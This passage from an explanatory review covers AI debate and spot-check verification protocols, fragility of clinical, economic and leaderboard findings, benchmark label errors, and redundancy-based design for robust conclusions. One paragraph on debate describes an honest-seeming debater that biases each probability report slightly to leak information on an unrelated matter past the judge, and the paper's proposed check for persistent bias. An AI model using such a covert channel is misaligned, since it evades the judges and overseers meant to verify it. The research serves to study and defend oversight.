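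The single-AI protocols also require the checker to have a description of the task, including which questions to ask and how to combine the answers. This suits a contract review with a fixed checklist, but not an investigation into why a company failed, where the developer may be using an AI because nobody knows how to proceed. Chen and colleagues name this as an open problem.

In debate, Alice can invent the sub-claims as she goes, and only the rule for combining them has to be fixed in advance. But someone still has to confirm that her sub-claims settle the main claim. If she says that a drug is safe because most of 99 chosen studies found no harm, a human must be able to judge whether those were the right studies. Li and colleagues' protocol may reject a valid argument when the link between the sub-claims and the main claim is too hard to verify.

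### What debaters do besides win

Chen and colleagues doubt that debate's assumptions are realistic. The two debaters must be about equally capable, training must give them the right incentives, and one of them must be truthful, which is plausible only if lying is harder than refuting a lie. Li and colleagues' protocol weakens the last requirement because Bob can expose a lie without recognising it, though he must still be willing to follow the sampling procedure.

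A debater who wins honestly may still cause harm. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* points out that a debater usually has many correct arguments to choose from, and can pick and frame them to serve another purpose. In the protocol it analyses, Alice reports a probability at each step and the judge tolerates small inaccuracies. She can shift every report slightly in one direction to convey information about an unrelated matter without hurting her chance of winning. Each report reveals very little, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. As a partial remedy, the paper proposes that the opponent look for a persistent bias across several rounds, which makes more work for the judge.

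A single AI that has to answer a fixed list of questions has less opportunity to do this because it can't choose its evidence. It could still choose its evidence in a task where it picks the questions.

### When people carry out checks wrongly

The spot-check protocol assumes that a person who examines an entry always gets exactly the answer the source would give. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* instead treats the person as a checker who sometimes makes mistakes. Each additional check makes a false claim less likely to pass, but also makes a true claim more likely to be rejected by mistake.

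If a checker rejects a record at the first mismatch, the checker's own mistakes can cause many accurate records to be rejected. When a person wrongly reports a mismatch in 1% of checks, an accurate record has a 67% chance of passing 40 checks but only a 40% chance of passing 90. People can also accept false records because they overlook errors. If they miss a fifth of the false entries they examine, the chance that 40 checks fail to reveal that a record has too many errors rises from 13% to about 20%.

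Allowing a few mismatches means the checkers don't have to be perfect. Suppose the checker examines 200 entries and accepts up to five mismatches, and people independently make mistakes in 1% of checks, whether the entry is true or false. An accurate record then fails about 1.6% of the time, and a record with more than 5% false entries passes at most about 2% of the time. This takes five times as many judgments as the original 40.

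Smaller checks may also reduce slips. In one of the paper's examples, a person verifies the product of two matrices. Under assumed figures for mental effort, five quick randomised tests meet the target error rates, while multiplying the matrices by hand with the same total effort does not. But the paper has no data from human participants, and it describes a 2020 experiment in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their opinions of individual steps varied widely, and the combined verdict was unreliable.

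## How robust are real conclusions, and how can a task be made more so?

Chen and colleagues leave open the question of which realistic AI tasks are robust, and nobody seems to have surveyed this. But researchers in medicine, economics and machine learning have counted how many data points they must change or remove to overturn a conclusion. The number is often tiny, though some conclusions hold even after losing 5% or more of their data.

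### Clinical trials

A clinical trial often compares how many treated and untreated patients suffer some event, such as a heart attack. By convention, the difference is statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05, meaning that a useless treatment would produce a difference at least this large less than 5% of the time. In *The statistical significance of randomized controlled trial results is frequently fragile*, Walsh, Srinathan and colleagues (2014) proposed a fragility index to show how many patients a significant result depends on. The index is the number of patients in the group with fewer events who must be changed, one at a time, from "no event" to "event" before the p-value reaches 0.05.

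In one of their invented examples, 1 of 100 treated patients has a heart attack, compared with 9 of 100 on a placebo, and the p-value is 0.02. One more heart attack among the treated patients raises it to 0.06, so the index is 1. A trial with 200 heart attacks among 4,000 treated patients and 250 among 4,000 on a placebo has almost the same p-value, but its index is about 9.

Walsh and colleagues calculated the index for 399 trials with significant results from five leading medical journals. The median trial had 682 patients, and the median index was 8. A quarter of the trials had an index of 3 or less. Of the 306 trials that clearly reported how many patients dropped out, 53% had lost more patients than their index, so the missing outcomes could plausibly have changed the conclusion.

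Large trials can be fragile too. LIMIT-2, which tested magnesium in 2,316 patients with suspected heart attacks, reported 24% fewer deaths but had a fragility index of 1. Three years later, a trial with more than 58,000 patients found no benefit.

Schröder, Muensterer and Oetzmann von Sochaczewski (2022), in *Paediatric surgical trials, their fragility index, and why to avoid using it*, argue that the fragility index is little more than a less informative form of the p-value. In the trials they reviewed, those with an index of 1 had p-values from 0.003 to 0.039. The index also penalises small trials with large effects. In the invented examples, the treatment prevents 89% of heart attacks in the small trial and 20% in the large one, yet the large trial has the higher index.

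Schröder and colleagues add that careful planning makes trials fragile. Researchers usually recruit just enough patients to detect the smallest benefit worth having, so even a well-run trial tends to end with a p-value slightly below 0.05. This is a good reason not to grade trials by the index. It also means a study designed to use as little data as possible has almost no margin for wrong records.

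Another complaint is that the index depends on unusual patients. Alexander, Baer and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility measures for typical cases*, simulate a trial in which 20 of 400 treated patients and 15 of 400 untreated ones have an event. The difference is not significant, but it would be if seven of those 15 untreated patients had not had the event. Untreated patients who had an event make up less than 2% of the trial. Alexander and colleagues propose counting how many patients it takes before more than half of all possible groups of that size could change whether the result is significant, which here is about 18 instead of seven. Their index suits someone worried about ordinary mistakes, though the original is better for someone worried about an adversary.

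### Finding the most influential data points

For most statistical analyses, nobody can try every possible removal. There are about a billion ways to remove four data points from 400, and at one second each, testing them all would take 33 years. Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, use a shortcut:

1. Run the analysis with every data point given a weight of 1.
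2. For each point n, calculate how fast the result changes as that point's weight changes. This rate is the point's influence score, ψₙ.
3. Sort the points by score, and select the ones whose removal should push the result furthest towards the opposite conclusion.
4. Remove those points and run the analysis again.

The third step relies on a linear approximation. If S is the set of removed points, then

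new result ≈ old result − Σ_{n∈S} ψₙ.

Suppose 100 households gained £2 on average from a policy, and one of them gained £300. For an average, a point's influence score is its distance from the average divided by the number of points, which here is £298/100, or £2.98. The score therefore predicts that removing this household would turn the average gain of £2 into a loss of £0.98. The exact answer is a loss of £1.01.

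The approximation treats each point's effect as separate, so it becomes less accurate as the share of points removed grows. The final rerun guards against false alarms, because a conclusion that changes in the rerun is certainly fragile. Passing the test doesn't prove the conclusion is robust, since a better choice of points might still have changed it. The search takes little compute, and *Finding Most Influential Sets* describes a 2026 method that handles millions of observations.

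### Economic findings

Broderick and colleagues applied their search to several well-known economic experiments. In one, the state of Oregon used a lottery to decide who could apply for Medicaid, a public health insurance programme. In another, poor households in some Mexican villages received cash transfers, and researchers also measured spending by their ineligible neighbours. Others tested the effect of access to small loans.

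| Finding | What changes | Observations removed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicaid increases days unimpaired by poor health | Significance lost | 10 | 0.05% |
| Medicaid improves self-rated health | Sign reversed | 275 | 1.2% |
| Cash transfers raise spending by poor households (last period) | Sign reversed | 697 | 6.6% |
| Cash transfers raise spending by their neighbours (last period) | Significance lost | 3 | 0.07% |
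| Small loans lower business profits in Mexico | Sign reversed | 1 | 0.006% |

The last row is less alarming than it looks because the estimated effect on profits was already too small to distinguish from zero, so nobody should have relied on its sign. The Medicaid results are more troubling because most of them had p-values well below 0.01. In the cash-transfer study, three households determined whether the effect on neighbours was significant, even after its authors had excluded households with very high spending.

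Collecting more data of the same kind does not fix this fragility. A larger sample shrinks the standard error, the usual measure of an estimate's uncertainty, but not the effect of removing the most influential 1% of the data, because that 1% contains more data points as the sample grows. If the influence scores are bell-shaped, this removal shifts an estimate by about 0.027 times the noise, which is the standard error multiplied by the square root of the sample size. With a million observations, the shift is about 27 standard errors, so removing the right 1% can change the sign of an estimate that is 20 standard errors from zero.

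Broderick and colleagues suggest treating fragile results as less likely to hold in a somewhat different population, rather than discarding them. Random gaps in the data would rarely remove exactly the households a result depends on, but the people a survey misses are seldom a random sample.

### Rankings of language models

Chatbot Arena is a website where users compare answers from two language models and vote for the better one. It converts the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, described earlier for preference labels. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) adapted Broderick and colleagues' search to rankings based on such scores. Removing two of the 57,477 votes in one dataset made the top two models, both versions of GPT-4, swap places.

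In both those votes, one of the two leaders lost to a model ranked below 40th. The Bradley–Terry model gives a leader a near-certain chance of winning such a match, so an upset lowers the leader's score far more than a loss to a close rival does. A few careless or eccentric votes can therefore matter more than thousands of ordinary ones.

The next table gives the number of votes whose removal changes the top model on several platforms.

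| Platform | Judges | Votes removed | Total votes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Users | 2 | 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Chatbot Arena | AI models | 9 | 49,938 | 0.02% |
| Vision Arena | Users | 28 | 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena | Users | 18 | 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | Users | 61 | 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | Experts | 92 | 3,355 | 2.7% |

Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench is more robust because experts judge answers to 80 carefully designed questions. It also compares only six models, which may differ more in quality. Huang and colleagues recommend that platforms ask voters how confident they are, filter out prompts that don't separate good models from bad ones, and improve the quality of votes. But when two models are nearly equal, the sensible conclusion is a tie, and a ranking that has to name a winner will be fragile no matter how good the votes are.

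### Wrong answer keys

Benchmarks that score models against an answer key are also vulnerable to errors in the key itself. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used an algorithm to flag suspicious labels in ten popular test sets and had online workers review them. On average, at least 3.3% of labels were wrong, and about 6% were wrong in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A closer review by experts suggested the true figure for ImageNet was nearer 20%.

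Correcting the label errors found in ImageNet left the overall ranking of 34 models largely unchanged. On the mislabelled photographs alone, however, the order nearly reversed. NASNet, the best model by the original labels, came 29th by the corrected ones, while ResNet-18 went from last to first. The more powerful models had probably learned the labellers' habitual mistakes, which the original labels counted as correct. This has little effect on the overall ranking as long as such photographs are rare. If their share rose from about 3% to 9%, ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50.

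Random errors do much less damage than systematic ones. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026), a test of model safety across countries, reports that the ranking of models stayed almost the same across 1,000 simulations with randomly flipped labels. The paper notes that this does not rule out systematic bias in the labels.

Some newer benchmarks contain far more errors. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) reports that human checkers found about 41% of labels wrong in ImageNet-Hard, a collection of photographs that an earlier model had failed to classify. Collecting a model's failures also collects bad labels, because a model that correctly identifies a mislabelled photograph is marked wrong. *Jais 3* (2026) cites an estimate that 6.5% of questions in MMLU, a widely used exam-style test, contain errors, enough to affect rankings in the worst subjects. The paper's own audit of Arabic benchmarks removed 5.3% of items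 overall and 18.2% of one medical test.

These error rates depend on the checker. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) describes an audit of human preferences between chatbot responses. One AI model judged 191 of 450 suspicious labels to be wrong. At least two of three models agreed on 118 of these, and all three agreed on only 38.

According to *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026), developers often build new benchmarks from old ones and copy the wrong labels along with the right ones. A model that does well on three related benchmarks may therefore have benefited from the same wrong labels on all three.

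### A design procedure

Chen and colleagues leave a general theory of robustness through redundancy to future work. In the meantime, a designer can combine the methods in earlier sections with the lessons from these cases:

1. **List the inputs.** Include the ones that are easy to overlook, such as the rule that decides which papers count.
2. **Compute the margin.** For a vote, the tally is enough. For a statistical estimate, search for the most influential points and rerun the analysis without them.
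3. **Group inputs that share an origin.** Papers may share a laboratory or a dataset, web pages may share a publisher, and AI judges may share a developer.
4. **Count one vote per group.** If a group disagrees internally, use its majority or let it abstain.
5. **Replace "all must hold" steps with overlapping evidence where possible.** One error should not be able to break the whole argument.
6. **Protect the inputs that nobody can duplicate.** Spend the budget for careful checking on these.
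7. **Return "undecided" below a minimum margin.** Choose the minimum before seeing the result, or it will be tempting to lower it.

Suppose an argument has three steps, all of which must hold, and a source gets each step right 95% of the time. With one source per step, the whole argument is right about 86% of the time. With three independent sources per step and a majority vote on each, it is right about 98% of the time. As with the trees of votes, this redundancy protects less well against an adversary, who can defeat the argument by corrupting just two inputs on the same step.

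### Forty papers

Say an AI system has to decide whether a claim is true, and it finds 40 relevant papers, 28 supporting the claim and 12 opposing it. A strict majority is 21, so the conclusion holds even if any seven papers, or 17.5% of the total, are changed. Switching eight from support to opposition would produce a tie.

The designer then looks at where the papers come from. Nine of the 28 supporting papers are by one research group and rely on the same measuring instrument. If the instrument was faulty and correct readings would have reversed all nine findings, the count becomes 19 to 21. That single error reverses the conclusion, even though the tally seemed to tolerate seven.

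The right correction depends on how the mistake affected the readings. If the faulty readings are merely worthless, the designer should delete the nine papers instead of reversing them. That leaves 19 papers for the claim and 12 against, so the conclusion stands.

Counted by research group, the vote is 10 to 6. If one supporting group is wrong, the claim still wins 9 to 7, but if two are wrong, the vote is tied. The conclusion therefore tolerates one bad group out of 16, or about 6%. This is lower than 17.5% but more realistic, because errors are likely to affect whole groups.

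| Count | For | Against | Errors tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| By paper | 28 | 12 | 7 papers |
| By paper, after the largest group's findings reverse | 19 | 21 | Conclusion already reversed |
| By research group | 10 | 6 | 1 group |
| By research group, with one more group in favour | 11 | 6 | 2 groups |

If the designer requires the conclusion to tolerate two bad groups, the system should return "undecided" when the count is 10 to 6. One more independent group in favour would settle the matter, but another nine papers from the largest group would not change the count, so the designer knows to look next for evidence from new groups.

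The answer also depends on how the designer draws the groups. If four of the ten supporting groups took their data from the same public database, they should share one vote. The count is then 7 to 6, and one more error reverses it. It is worth trying several plausible groupings and relying on the conclusion only if it holds under all of them.

Counting by group has drawbacks. A careful laboratory with nine sound studies gets no more weight than a group with one weak study. Someone who wants to manipulate the result can also publish under several names. The designer can reduce this risk by requiring evidence that a group is independent before giving it a vote.

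### Tasks that redundancy cannot fix

Some conclusions depend on a single fact. For example, whether a patient can safely take penicillin may depend on whether they are allergic to it. Ten hospital records that mention an allergy may all be copied from one note written decades ago, so a vote among them adds almost nothing. An allergy test gives new evidence, and its errors are independent of the note's. Similarly, someone who doubts that a contract was signed can learn more by examining the original than by collecting more emails that mention it.

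A mathematical proof can fail because of one bad step, so even small error rates matter in a long proof. A reviewer who judges each step correctly 99.9% of the time has only a 37% chance of judging every step of a 1,000-step proof correctly. Several reviewers can help, but they may all overlook the same subtle gap. A proof checker is a program that checks every step mechanically and accepts it only if it follows from fixed logical rules. People then have to trust only the checker, the assumptions and the translation of the claim into formal language. The translation needs particular care, because researchers have found many errors in datasets of English sentences translated into logic.

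Confirming a reported flaw is much easier than showing that no flaw exists. If one of 100 reviewers reports that a certain input crashes a program, the other 99 votes are irrelevant, because anyone can check the report by running the program on that input. To show that the program never crashes, a thousand successful tests may not be enough, since they may all miss the one input that crashes it, whereas a formal proof can cover every input. For a physical object such as an aircraft part, the equivalent of a proof is a scan of the whole part instead of a few samples.

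Redesigning the task also helps little when the evidence is closely balanced. If 21 papers support a claim and 19 oppose it, no fair way of counting them will produce a large margin. Broderick and colleagues similarly argue that when an effect is small compared with the noise in the data, the investigator has to ask a different question or find different data. A direct measurement of the disputed quantity may do more to settle the question than another 40 similar papers, as the larger trial of magnesium for heart attacks did. Until someone makes that measurement, the system should return "undecided".
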